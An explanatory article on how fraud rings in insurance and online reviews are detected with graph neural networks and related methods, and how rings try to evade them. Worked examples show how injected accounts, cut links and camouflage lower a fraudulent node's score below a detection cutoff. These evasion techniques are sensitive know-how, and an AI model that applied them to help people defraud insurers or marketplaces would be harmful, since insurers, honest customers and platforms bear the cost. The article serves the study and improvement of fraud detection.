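# Adversarial attacks by fraud rings on graph-based fraud detection in insurance and e-commerce

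## Fraud rings, the graphs they appear in, and how a graph neural network scores a node

A fraud ring is a group of people or accounts that commit fraud together. Insurers and online marketplaces look for rings by turning their records into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. A node may stand for a claim, an account or a review, and a link for something that two nodes share, such as an address, a device or an author. A graph neural network (GNN) then scores how suspicious each node is, using the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Members of a ring tend to share things, so the links can expose them. But because the score depends on neighbours, a ring can also influence it. The ring can make its members look honest by adding accounts, reviews or claims, or by cutting some of its visible links. Researchers call this deliberate manipulation of a model's input an adversarial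 attack.

### Three kinds of ring

In a staged car accident, two drivers collide on purpose and then claim on their insurance. The British call this "crash for cash", and Zurich notes that some fraudsters may claim for accidents that never happened. The ring often extends beyond the drivers. Aviva (2026) describes a deliberate collision that led to £470,000 in claims for injuries and for replacement cars hired on credit. The case collapsed when video evidence showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene, and two sisters were later convicted of conspiracy to defraud. In the United States, investigators of crash rings often find networks of claimants, medical providers and repair shops, according to Insurify's *Tighter Enforcement Driving Rising Auto Insurance Fraud Numbers, Experts Say*.

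Health insurance rings need a plausible medical record, and fraudsters may work with doctors or insurance agents to obtain fake diagnoses (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025, *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*). Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FraudAuditor*, studied a variant in China in which insured patients buy reimbursed drugs and resell them. To cash out quickly, the ring must gather a large quantity of drugs in a short time, so its members buy together, preferably at clinics and pharmacies in poorly regulated rural or community areas.

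Review fraud needs the least equipment. One person can post fake reviews of a product under several accounts, and paid crowd workers do the same on a larger scale.

Figures on the scale of this fraud come mostly from insurers, who count the fraud they detect and don't separate rings from individuals. British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to Association of British Insurers data in LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. The most common type was the exaggerated loss, with 26,900 cases, which a policyholder can commit alone. Contrived incidents or losses, the category closest to ring fraud, rose 30% to around 5,600 cases, or about 6% of the total, though these can also involve people acting alone.

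Individual insurers disagree about the trend. Allianz UK (2026) reported an 84% rise in staged accidents in 2025, while Aviva sees fraudsters moving away from staged collisions and towards inflated bills for repairs, car hire and injuries. The industry-wide increase is better evidence than either report, because each company sees only its own customers. But any count of detected fraud, including the industry's, can also rise because insurers search harder.

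In November, Simms (2026) reported in *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* that Zurich UK had detected a record £109.3 million of fraud in 4,359 casualty, motor and property claims over 12 months. Zurich detected £17.9 million of it using analytics and AI, according to TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'*. In China, a government inspection found more than 22.3 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) of improper spending at health institutions for 2020, but that sum covers every kind of misuse, not collusion alone. In one standard research collection of hotel and restaurant reviews, Yelp's own filter had marked 14.5% as spam.

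### From records to a graph

An insurance claim names many parties besides the claimant. Zurich's fraud software picks out the individuals, addresses, businesses and solicitors connected with a claim, then shows the handler any other claims, policies or warning flags attached to them.

A South African case shows why those connections matter. Between 26 August and 2 September 2026, people posing as relatives of the same dead woman lodged funeral claims of R50,000 each with four insurers. Each insurer saw a claim for an ordinary amount on a registered death. XTND, a company that pools claims data across insurers, connected the four claims through the woman's identity, their timing, and a doctor and funeral parlour linked to 25 other claims. This account comes from XTND itself, in ITWeb's *Veritas thwarts R100m in fraudulent insurance claims*, but three people later admitted taking part in the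 scheme.

A designer can give a doctor a node with a link to each claim, or leave the doctor out and link the claims directly to one another. If one doctor appears on 29 claims, the first design needs 29 links, while the second links every pair of claims and needs 29 × 28 / 2 = 406. Choi and colleagues used claims as the only nodes in LifeIns, a medical insurance graph built from a real company's data. It has 122,792 claims and 912,833 links, and the company's experts chose the link types.

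A shared device or internet address can link online accounts and transactions in the same way. Where records share no identifier, behaviour can link them. Zhou and colleagues connected patients who visited the same place at nearly the same time, and let auditors set the threshold, for example more than five joint visits, each within 15 minutes. The threshold matters because honest patients can also turn up together repeatedly, for instance when a specialist in a chronic disease sees patients only at certain hours.

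YelpChi, the collection of Yelp reviews mentioned above, is a standard test bed for this research. Its nodes are reviews, which *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) connects by three relations, or types of link. For each relation, the table gives the number of links and the average share of a fraudulent review's neighbours that are also fraudulent.

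| Relation between two reviews | Links | Fraudulent share of a fraudulent review's neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same user | 49,315 | 90% |
| Same product, same month | 573,616 | 5% |
| Same product, same star rating | 3,402,743 | 5% |
| All relations merged | 3,846,979 | 7% |

The merged total is smaller than the sum of the rows because some pairs of reviews share more than one relation. Dou and colleagues started with 45,954 reviews. Choi and colleagues kept the largest connected part, which has 45,900 reviews (6,656 of them fraudulent) and 3,846,910 links, or about 168 neighbours per review. The labels "fraudulent" and "honest" come from Yelp's filter, not from an investigation.

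Choi and colleagues constructed rings for YelpChi, which does not list any, by grouping fake reviews that had the same author or that were about the same product in the same month. This produced 1,435 groups averaging about five reviews each.

### How the network computes a score

A GNN works in rounds, or layers. In each round every node collects information from its neighbours and updates its own description, a process known as message passing. Dou and colleagues write the update for a node *v* as

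$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\left(h_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \mathrm{AGG}^{(l)}\left(\{h_{u,r}^{(l-1)} : (v,u) \in E_r^{(l)}\}\big|_{r=1}^{R}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that describes node *v* after round *l*. Before the first round, it is the list of the node's features, such as the 32 features of each YelpChi review. The set $E_r$ holds the links of relation *r*, and *R* is the number of relations. AGG condenses the descriptions of all the neighbours *u* into one, for instance by taking their mean. The symbol ⊕ combines the result with the node's own description, by adding the two or placing them side by side, and σ is a nonlinear function. After the last round, a small classifier turns each description into a score for fraud and a score for honesty, and the node gets the label with the higher score. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its labels match the known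 ones as closely as possible.

After two rounds a node has received information from its neighbours' neighbours, and after *k* rounds from every node within *k* links. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the order of the neighbours makes no difference and that every node goes through the same update. A trained network can therefore process a graph of any size, including one that has grown since training. Choi and colleagues excluded three fraud detectors from their experiments because those detectors could not handle nodes added after training.

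A small example shows the effect of the mean. Suppose that each node carries one number instead of a list: a suspicion score between 0 and 1, computed from its own features. A fraudulent review has five neighbours, of which four are accomplices scored 0.9 and one is an honest review scored 0.1. The neighbourhood average is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.9 + 0.1}{5} = \frac{3.7}{5} = 0.74$$

Suppose the review is well written and scores only 0.3. A graph-free detector, the same kind of learner trained on node features alone, would let it through because 0.3 is below the cutoff of 0.5. If the GNN gives equal weight to the review and its neighbourhood, which scores 0.74, the combined score is (0.3 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.52, just over the cutoff. A real network learns its weights and passes on lists of numbers rather than single scores, but high-scoring neighbours still raise the review's score.

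### Homophily, class imbalance and AUC

The calculation works because most of the neighbours are accomplices. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to have the same label, and heterophily is the tendency to have different ones. In YelpChi, fraudulent reviews are strongly homophilic under the same-user relation and strongly heterophilic under the other two. One of those two links a restaurant's fake five-star reviews to all its honest ones. If 5% of a fraudulent review's neighbours are also fraudulent, as in the table, a review with 20 neighbours has one accomplice among them. The average then falls to (0.9 + 19 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.14, which hides the fraudulent review.

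Merging the relations does not solve the problem, because same-user links make up only about 1.3% of the merged graph. Dou and colleagues therefore average within each relation before combining the results. They attribute the low figures partly to camouflage, in which a fraudulent node is made to resemble honest ones in its features or links, and partly to class imbalance. Honest nodes far outnumber fraudulent ones, so a fraudster will have mostly honest neighbours under almost any broad relation.

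Class imbalance also makes accuracy a poor measure of a detector. In LifeIns, 1,264 claims, or about 1%, are fraudulent, so a program that labels every claim honest is about 99% accurate but detects no fraud. Researchers prefer the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fraudulent node as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. GAGA, a GNN designed for fraud detection, reached 0.90 on YelpChi in experiments by Choi and colleagues.

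AUC summarises how well a detector ranks all the nodes, so a ring of five can evade detection without noticeably changing it. For attacks, Choi and colleagues instead report the misclassification rate, which is the share of the ring's fraudulent nodes that the detector scores as honest. Detectors miss some fraud even without an attack, so this rate must be compared with a baseline. GAGA already misclassified 28% of the ring reviews on the unaltered YelpChi graph.

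### The vocabulary of attack

A ring's target nodes are the fraudulent claims, reviews or accounts that it wants the detector to score as honest. An attack node is any new node that the ring adds to change the target nodes' scores.

In an evasion attack, the ring alters the graph that a detector scores after it has been trained on clean data. A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the training data, so that the detector learns the wrong patterns. Choi and colleagues study evasion because they consider training sets too large to corrupt easily. The two kinds of attack can overlap at a company that retrains often, because attack nodes that evade detection and are recorded as honest become part of the next training set.

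Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the detector's design and all its learned weights. A black-box attacker has neither, and usually trains a stand-in, called the surrogate model, designs the attack on it, and then uses that attack against the real detector, called the victim model. In one set of experiments, Choi and colleagues designed their attacks on a GCN, a basic type of GNN, and tested them on three detectors built specifically for fraud. Although these were black-box attacks, the attacker could see the whole original graph and some of the labels, which is far more than an outsider would ordinarily know about an insurer's claims.

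The budget limits how much the attacker may change. Choi and colleagues state the ring's problem as

$$\min_{G'} \sum_{t \in T} \mathbb{I}(\hat{y}_t = y_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V_{\text{in}}| \le \Delta, \; |E_{\text{in}}| \le \eta$$

The ring looks for the altered graph *G′* in which the detector correctly labels the fewest target nodes *T*, while adding at most Δ attack nodes and η links. The indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the predicted label matches the true one and 0 otherwise. The budget grows with the ring's neighbourhood but is capped, because a very large attack would be both easy and conspicuous. On YelpChi it averaged about 25 attack nodes and 2,120 links per ring, a large budget for groups of about five reviews.

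Finally, an attacker may modify the existing graph or only add to it. A graph modification attack changes the features or links of existing nodes. Choi and colleagues consider this less practical, since altering records that the platform holds takes privileged access. But a ring has some control over its own links. If the review in the example could drop its links to three of its four accomplices, its neighbourhood average would fall from 0.74 to 0.5.

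A graph injection attack adds new nodes and links and leaves the existing ones in place. In practice, the ring opens accounts, posts reviews or files claims. Suppose it links five attack nodes to the same review, each with a low score of 0.1. The neighbourhood average drops to (3.7 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.42, and the combined score drops from 0.52 to 0.36. The review is now below the cutoff, although its text and old links have not changed.

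## What the graph adds to fraud detection

The main argument for using links is that they are harder to change than the contents of a claim or review. A fraudster can easily reword a review or vary the amounts claimed, but using a new phone, address, bank account and set of partners each time takes money and effort. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020) built a fraud detection system for insurance sold on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In *InfDetect*, they argue that links between accomplices are more stable than features such as the number of claims filed in the past month, which can lose their value as soon as fraudsters change tactics.

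Fraudsters can disguise links, though. Chen and colleagues describe fraudsters who buy cheap phones in bulk to register fake accounts. These accounts had unusually many links to devices, so the workaround left its own trace. Other fraudsters sent money to one another through an account with a clean record, which removed the direct link between them. A two-layer GNN can still connect them through that account.

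### Return-freight insurance at Alibaba

Return-freight insurance pays the postage when an online shopper sends back an unwanted item. Fraudsters exploit it by getting discounted shipping from a partner express company and claiming the regular price. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Alibaba's version received thousands of potentially fraudulent claims a day and that organised groups did the most damage.

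The team considered three graphs. The last column of the table shows the share of neighbour pairs in which both nodes are fraudulent, a measure from Chen and colleagues.

| Graph | Meaning of a link | Nodes | Links | Clustering of fraud |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Device-sharing | An account logged in on a device | 3 million | 6 million | 0.80 |
| Transaction | Two accounts exchanged money | 2 million | 2 million | 0.16 |
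| Friendship | Two users are friends on Alipay, a payment app | 8 million | 11 million | 0.04 |

The measure does not adjust for the share of fraudulent accounts in each graph, which may explain part of the gap. Still, fraudulent accounts clearly clustered in the device-sharing graph, and Liang and colleagues chose it for their detector. It contained accounts that had filed a claim within a 30-day period and the devices they had used in the past 40 days. The team removed every account that shared no device with another, so a fraudster who worked alone on a separate phone did not appear in the graph.

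The labels came from an older rule-based system that sorted accounts into "high risk" and "no observable risk". Liang and colleagues trusted the "high risk" label more, because the rules had missed some fraud. So they trained on only a random 25% of the "no observable risk" accounts, which reduced the penalty for flagging an account that the rules had passed.

They compared three detectors, all of which used 50 features of each account, drawn from its claims, shipping and shopping history. The first was a set of boosted decision trees, a graph-free detector that adds up the outputs of many small trees. The second gave the same kind of trees an extra input, a node embedding, which is a list of numbers that describes an account's position in the graph. The third was a GNN that learned how much weight to give each neighbour. The team scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of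 flagged accounts that are fraudulent) with recall (the share of fraudulent accounts that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The boosted trees scored 0.547, the trees with embeddings 0.535 and the GNN 0.623. Adding the graph as an embedding did not help, while the GNN, which combined the links with the neighbours' features, did better. But these are offline figures that measure agreement with the old rules, so a detector lost points for catching a fraudster the rules had missed.

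The live results are better evidence of accuracy. Each month an insurance expert checked a random 300 of the accounts the system flagged, and more than 80% were fraudulent. The system also covered 44% more suspicious accounts than the rules and saved an estimated $10,000 or more a month.

However, the 44% increase is weak evidence for the graph. In the offline test, the GNN also found 44% more suspicious accounts, but the boosted trees found 47% more without using any links. The GNN did usually have higher precision and recall than the trees. Liang and colleagues compared the live system only with the rules, so its results do not separate the effect of the graph from that of machine learning in general.

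### Other insurance on the same marketplace

InfDetect extended the approach to other products, and its most striking live result has the same difficulty. Sellers on Taobao can buy security deposit insurance instead of freezing a large sum as a guarantee. The insurer compensates buyers for poor-quality goods and later recovers the money from the seller. Chen and colleagues tested InfDetect live against the older rules for one month, and it cut the fraud rate by 76%.

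The new detector combined boosted trees with an embedding of the transaction graph, which had about 500,000 nodes and 800,000 links for each day. In offline tests, adding the embedding raised the AUC from 0.9650 to 0.9661. Recall at a fixed precision improved more, by about two percentage points at one threshold and five at another. Most of the 76% reduction may therefore have come from replacing rules with trees. The result also shows that the best relation to use depends on the type of fraud. Payments revealed little about return-freight fraud but helped here, where buyers and sellers colluded.

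For a third product, order insurance, the team classified individual purchases in a graph of 100 million accounts and a billion links between buyers and sellers. In offline tests, the detector found 89% of the fraud. In live use, it halved the compensation paid and saved tens of thousands of dollars a day. It scored each item separately, as the return-freight detector did, while some later systems classify whole groups.

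More recent live figures also don't make clear how much links contribute. Zurich UK's figure for fraud detected with analytics and AI, for example, combines the results of all such tools. The South African funeral claims are clearer evidence that links help detect fraud, but on a much smaller scale.

### Do fraudulent insurance claims cluster?

In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020), Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues tested the assumption behind these systems on about two million claims from one insurer. They linked each claim to its policyholders, brokers and garages, and to the experts who assessed the damage. They aimed to detect motor fraud, but the network also included fire, liability and work accident claims.

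On average, 0.269% of the claims that shared a party with a fraudulent claim were known frauds, compared with 0.154% of those that shared a party with a claim investigators had cleared. Both rates are low because the insurer formally investigated fewer than 1% of its claims each year. Among claims connected through another claim, the rates were nearly equal (0.0894% for fraudulent claims and 0.0884% for cleared ones).

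Repeated contact between people was a much stronger signal. When the same two people appeared together in two investigated claims, both claims were fraudulent in 71% of cases and only one was fraudulent in 12%. When the shared parties were a person and a company, both claims were fraudulent in 33% of cases.

Some of this clustering may reflect where investigators looked. One of the insurer's rules flagged claims linked to a known fraudulent claim as suspicious, so investigators were more likely to find fraud near other fraud.

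To rank claims by their closeness to known fraud, Óskarsdóttir and colleagues used BiRank, a relative of Google's PageRank for graphs with two kinds of node. It repeats two updates until the scores settle:

$$\mathbf{c} = \alpha S\mathbf{p} + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{c}^0, \qquad \mathbf{p} = S^{T}\mathbf{c}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

The vectors **c** and **p** hold the scores of the claims and the parties. The vector **c**⁰ has a 1 for each known fraudulent claim and a 0 for the others, and α sets the relative weight of the links and this prior knowledge. In an unweighted network, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if party *j* is involved in claim *i* and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of links to claim *i* and party *j*.

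Dividing by the number of links keeps a business with many claims from passing much suspicion to each of them. Suppose a known fraudulent claim and a new claim each have four parties and share one policyholder with no other claims. Ignoring α, the policyholder passes $1/\sqrt{8} \times 1/\sqrt{8} = 1/8$ of the first claim's score to the second. If the shared party is instead a garage with 500 claims, the fraction is $1/\sqrt{2000} \times 1/\sqrt{2000} = 1/2000$.

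The team tested the method offline on past claims, using known frauds from the first five years as the source of suspicion and claims from the sixth as the test set. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, reached an AUC of 0.662 with the ordinary features of the claim and policyholder. Adding the BiRank scores and other network features, such as the share of neighbouring claims known to be fraudulent, raised the AUC to 0.792. The most suspicious tenth of the claims then contained about 38% of the known fraud, up from 21%.

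A student thesis from the University of Twente, *Evaluating Generalisability, Limitations, and Adaptations in Social Network Analytics-Based Insurance Fraud Detection*, repeated the work on other insurance data and confirmed both the clustering and the benefit of network features. Adding links for shared resources and accounting for the recency of known fraud made little further difference. The thesis also identified limitations in the original experiment, so the evidence that network features help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help.

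### Decision trees with neighbourhood averages

The logistic regression shows that a detector can use links without being a GNN. In *GADBench*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2023) tested a particularly simple alternative. For each node, they averaged the features of its neighbours, then averaged those averages over the neighbours again. This step requires no training. They then gave the results, along with the node's own features, to an ensemble of decision trees. In the earlier example, the trees would receive the review's own score of 0.3 and its neighbourhood average of 0.74 as two separate columns.

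Tang and colleagues compared 29 models on ten datasets, including social networks, reviews and payments. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, scaled from 0 to 100. It is stricter than AUC when fraud is rare. If a detector ranks the only ten fraudulent nodes among 1,000 in places 11 to 20, its AUC is 0.99 but its AUPRC is only 33, because its first ten alarms are all false.

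Two other studies allow a similar comparison. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) includes a graph of 148,800 users of a review service, with links between users who often review the same organisations. The task is to find the users who post fraudulent reviews.

In *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection*, Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025) used Allianz Benelux data on Belgian companies and their administrators to detect lies told to obtain insurance or a lower premium. Their method follows paths of up to two links from a node and joins the features along each path into a row. Boosted trees score each row, and the node's score is the weighted average of its rows' scores. They also tried the method on a public dataset of healthcare providers.

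All the figures below are areas under the precision–recall curve from offline tests.

| Test | Trees without links | Trees with neighbours' features | Best GNN tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tang and colleagues, mean of nine datasets | 55.0 | 59.0 | 49.6 |
| Bazhenov and colleagues, fraudulent reviewers | 74.5 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| Vandervorst and colleagues, companies | 75 | 77 | 76 |
| Vandervorst and colleagues, administrators | 38 | 46 | 41 |
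| Vandervorst and colleagues, healthcare providers | 67 | 65 | 60 |

The links improved the trees' scores in four of the five rows, usually by a few points. The largest gain was for administrators, for whom the insurer's data included only an age category and a gender. The healthcare providers already had four informative features, including their number of claims and average payment, and adding their neighbours' features slightly reduced the score. A graph therefore seems to help most when a node's own record contains little information.

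In the table's average over nine datasets, even tree models that used no link data beat every GNN. Tang and colleagues tentatively suggest that trees do better because fraudulent nodes form small, scattered clusters among honest ones, and trees can cut out many separate regions while GNNs tend to draw smooth boundaries. GNNs were more competitive on datasets whose features came from text. They also did best on most of GraphLand's 14 datasets, but many of those tasks, such as predicting traffic speeds, are unrelated to fraud.

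On YelpChi, GNN performance depended heavily on how the model handled different relations. A basic GNN that merged all the relations scored 20.9, not far above the 14.5 expected from random ranking, while trees scored 84.0 without links and 91.1 with neighbourhood averages. CARE-GNN, which Dou and colleagues designed to keep the relations separate, did far better than the basic GNN. In a separate comparison, it scored 81.1 against 87.0 for trees with averages when 70% of the reviews had labels. With only 100 labelled reviews, 20 of them fraudulent, CARE-GNN scored 68.7 and the trees scored 24.8.

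That result does not mean GNNs generally outperform other detectors when labels are scarce. *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba, 2026) compares untuned detectors given the same 100 labels on each of 17 datasets. A random forest with neighbourhood averages had a mean AUPRC of 33.2, and none of the four GNNs exceeded 29.9. The best result, 39.0, came from a tabular foundation model that also received information about each node's neighbours. Such a model is a network pretrained to classify the rows of a table from a few labelled examples. Nine of the datasets contain artificial anomalies, which can be easier or harder to detect than real fraud, so the averages are only a rough guide to performance on insurance claims.

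Another problem with benchmarks is that many give a model the links and features of the test nodes during training, though not their labels, while an insurer must score claims that did not exist when it trained its detector. Tang and colleagues tested both settings on Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin payments. BWGNN, a GNN designed to find anomalies, scored 86.6 when the test nodes were visible during training and 22.5 when they were hidden. Trees with neighbourhood averages fell only from 89.6 to 76.2. On a graph of loans, however, a GNN did better than the trees when the test nodes were hidden, though every model scored below 5.

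The success of trees supports using simpler models that still draw on the graph. A fraud ring can also attack these models, because new neighbours change the averages used as inputs to the trees, just as they change the messages in a GNN. Such an attack can remove the benefit of using the links.

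## How fraudsters disguise single accounts, and detectors built to see through it

A fraudster can make a node look honest by changing its features or its links, which Dou and colleagues call feature camouflage and relation camouflage. Feature camouflage can fool any detector. The fraudster might change how an account behaves, put special characters in a fake review to get past text filters, or generate the text with a language model. Relation camouflage, which affects only detectors that use links, involves posting ordinary reviews or connecting to reputable users so that most of the account's neighbours are honest.

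Dou and colleagues looked for both kinds of camouflage in YelpChi. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features of linked reviews had an average similarity of 0.83 when the same user wrote them and 0.79 when they were about the same product in the same month. Yet a fraudulent review's neighbours are mostly fraudulent when linked by user and mostly honest when linked by product and month. A plain comparison of features therefore does little to separate accomplices from honest neighbours. Dou and colleagues attribute the high similarity to feature camouflage, but the 32 features may record too little about each review.

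### How honest neighbours dilute a score

Relation camouflage exploits the averaging step of a GNN. In the earlier example, the scores of the fraudulent review's five neighbours added up to 3.7, for an average of 0.74. If the fraudster adds *k* neighbours scored 0.1, the average becomes

$$\frac{3.7 + 0.1k}{5 + k}$$

Five added neighbours lower the average to 0.42, as before, but the first has the largest effect, lowering it to 0.63 on its own. The review's own score is 0.3, so its combined score is then (0.3 + 0.63) / 2 = 0.47, already below the cutoff of 0.5.

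The number of links this disguise requires depends on how many neighbours the node already has. A review with 168 neighbours, the YelpChi average, would need another 168 for the same drop from 0.74 to 0.42. The score of a node with no neighbours is much easier to lower. Suppose the detector judges such a review only by its own score of 0.8. Adding a single link to a node scored 0.1 lowers the result to (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, and the review passes as honest.

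### FRAUDAR

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) detects fraud by finding unusually dense blocks in the graph, which form when many accounts review the same few products. Fraudsters hired to promote certain products have to review them, and adding links to honest products cannot change the dense block those reviews create.

FRAUDAR takes a graph with accounts on one side and products on the other, and needs no labels. It measures the density of a set *S* of accounts and products as

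$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{(i,j) \in E \\ i,j \in S}} \frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)}$$

The sum covers reviews by accounts in *S* of products in *S*, and $d_j$ is the total number of reviews of product *j*. The logarithm gives less weight to reviews of popular products, which attract many honest customers. An analyst can also add a prior suspicion score for each account, product or review.

The algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node that contributes least to the sum. It then returns the densest set of nodes from any stage of this process. Hooi and colleagues proved that this set is at least half as dense as the densest set in the graph.

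Suppose the ring's accounts also review a hundred popular restaurants. The density of the block stays the same, because those links lead out of the block and do not enter the sum, and they leave $d_j$ unchanged for the promoted products. If the weights depended on the number of reviews per account, a fraudster could make each fake review count for less by posting more ordinary ones, which would lower the density.

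Hooi and colleagues also derived a limit on the number of fake reviews that *m* accounts can post on *n* products without detection:

$$2(m+n)\, g(\hat{S})\, \log(m/\lambda + 5)$$

Here $\hat{S}$ is the block that FRAUDAR returns, and λ is the smallest share of any promoted product's reviews that comes from the ring. With λ set to 0.5 on a TripAdvisor graph, 50 accounts promoting 100 products had to keep the block's density below 2% of all possible links, which means fewer than 100 reviews, or less than one per product on average. The limit was loosest on an Amazon graph, because a ring is hard to distinguish where honest blocks are also dense. The proof concerns only density, so FRAUDAR may return a different group from the ring.

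In a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts in which 68% of possible links were present. The team checked samples without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged. They classed 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers.

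A ring can still avoid forming a dense block by spreading its reviews over more accounts. If 20 accounts each review the same five products, they create 100 links among 25 nodes, an unweighted density of 4. If 100 accounts post one review each, the products still get 100 fake reviews, but the density is only 100/105, or 0.95. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) identifies this kind of reduced synchrony as a weakness of FRAUDAR. In this example, the ring needs five times as many accounts to exploit it.

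### CARE-GNN and PC-GNN

GNNs can use features to decide which neighbours to trust. CARE-GNN, which Dou and colleagues designed for this purpose, takes a graph with several relations, the nodes' features and some known labels. A small network first predicts whether each node is fraudulent from the node's own description *h*. The similarity of two nodes depends on the gap between their predictions:

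$$S(v,u) = 1 - \left|\sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_v)) - \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_u))\right|$$

MLP is the small network, and σ is a function that limits the range of the network's output. Because the network learns from known labels, it can give more weight to the features that distinguish fraud, which a plain comparison cannot do.

For each relation *r*, CARE-GNN keeps only the most similar share $p_r$ of a node's neighbours and averages their descriptions to get $h_{v,r}$. It then updates the node:

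$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{AGG}\left(h_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \{p_r\, h_{v,r}^{(l)}\}_{r=1}^{R}\right)\right)$$

In this formula ⊕ means addition, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $p_r$ also serves as the weight of its relation.

CARE-GNN sets the shares with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to a reward. Each share $p_r$ starts at 0.5. After each pass through the training data, it rises by 0.02 if the selected neighbours of known fraudulent nodes have become more similar to them on average, and falls by 0.02 if they have become less similar. The adjustment stops when the rises and falls over ten passes nearly cancel out.

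The diluted review from the example has ten neighbours, four scored 0.9 and six scored 0.1. Suppose its own features are suspicious enough to score 0.8. With $p_r$ at 0.5, CARE-GNN keeps the five most similar neighbours, which are the four accomplices and one honest review. The neighbours' average score goes back up from 0.42 to 0.74.

In the original tests on YelpChi, with 40% of the reviews used for training, CARE-GNN had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.562 for the best GNN that did not filter neighbours. The other dataset covers 11,944 reviewers of musical instruments on Amazon. Dou and colleagues labelled reviewers as fraudulent if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", a label that may reflect unpopularity as much as fraud. CARE-GNN had an AUC of 0.897 on this dataset, but the small network that predicts labels from a node's own features did about as well.

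The filter works only if the fraudulent node's own features look suspicious. If feature camouflage lowers the review's score to 0.3, its accomplices become the dissimilar neighbours, and the filter removes them. Tests of detectors that learn without labels also suggest that filtering is unreliable. *CAMERA* (2026) reports that methods that cut links between dissimilar nodes did well on data from Reddit but poorly on other datasets, such as one from Instagram.

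*Pick and Choose* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2021) introduced PC-GNN, which takes the same inputs and also filters neighbours by a learned distance. It adds a remedy for class imbalance by making the chance of picking a node for training inversely proportional to how common its label is. Honest reviews outnumber fraudulent ones by 5.9 to 1 in YelpChi, so PC-GNN is 5.9 times as likely to pick a fraudulent review as an honest one with similar links.

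PC-GNN also addresses missing links between fraudsters, who may avoid trading with one another so that investigators can't connect them. It links each known fraudulent node to other known fraudulent nodes with similar predictions. This step requires the node's label, so it can improve training but cannot restore the missing links of a new, unlabelled account.

### GAGA

Filtering discards information that may be useful. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs*, instead sorted the neighbours by label. Their detector, GAGA, divides a node's neighbours into honest (−), fraudulent (+) and unlabelled (\*) groups and condenses each group separately:

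$$H_v = [h^{-}, h^{+}, h^{*}], \qquad h^{i} = \frac{1}{|V_i|^{\alpha}} \sum_{u \in V_i} x_u$$

Here $V_i$ is one of the three groups, $x_u$ holds the features of neighbour *u*, and setting α to 1 gives the ordinary mean. If investigators have confirmed that the four accomplices in the example are fraudulent, $h^{+}$ stays at 0.9 no matter how many honest neighbours the fraudster adds.

GAGA repeats the calculation for each relation and for nodes two links away. YelpChi has three relations, so GAGA describes each review with 21 lists of numbers. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns how much weight to give each list, and a classifier produces the probability of fraud.

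Wang and colleagues compared GAGA with earlier detectors, using 40% of the nodes for training.

| Detector | YelpChi AUC | YelpChi AUPRC | Amazon AUC | Amazon AUPRC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCN, a basic GNN | 0.59 | 21.8 | 0.84 | 46.6 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.79 | 39.7 | 0.88 | 76.1 |
| PC-GNN | 0.82 | 48.0 | 0.95 | 84.4 |
| GAGA with plain averages | 0.91 | 69.8 | 0.95 | 85.8 |
| GAGA | 0.94 | 80.1 | 0.96 | 88.2 |

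The fourth row shows that GAGA kept about two-thirds of its AUPRC lead over PC-GNN on YelpChi without sorting neighbours by label, so the sorting explains only part of the improvement. Results are also hard to compare between studies. CARE-GNN's AUPRC of 39.7 is less than half the 81.1 that Tang and colleagues measured with 70% of the reviews labelled. The extra labels probably don't explain the whole gap, since Dou and colleagues found that CARE-GNN gained little from more training data.

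GAGA needs many labels. Its AUC on YelpChi fell to 0.88 when Wang and colleagues used 10% of the reviews for training, and to 0.70 with 1%. This is a serious limitation in insurance, where investigators may check fewer than 1% of claims in a year, as in the data of Óskarsdóttir and colleagues. If none of a node's neighbours have labels, GAGA puts them all in the unlabelled group and reduces to ordinary averaging.

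*Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (Zhuo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also criticised detectors that exclude dissimilar neighbours. Its detector, PMP, keeps these neighbours but processes fraudulent and honest ones differently.

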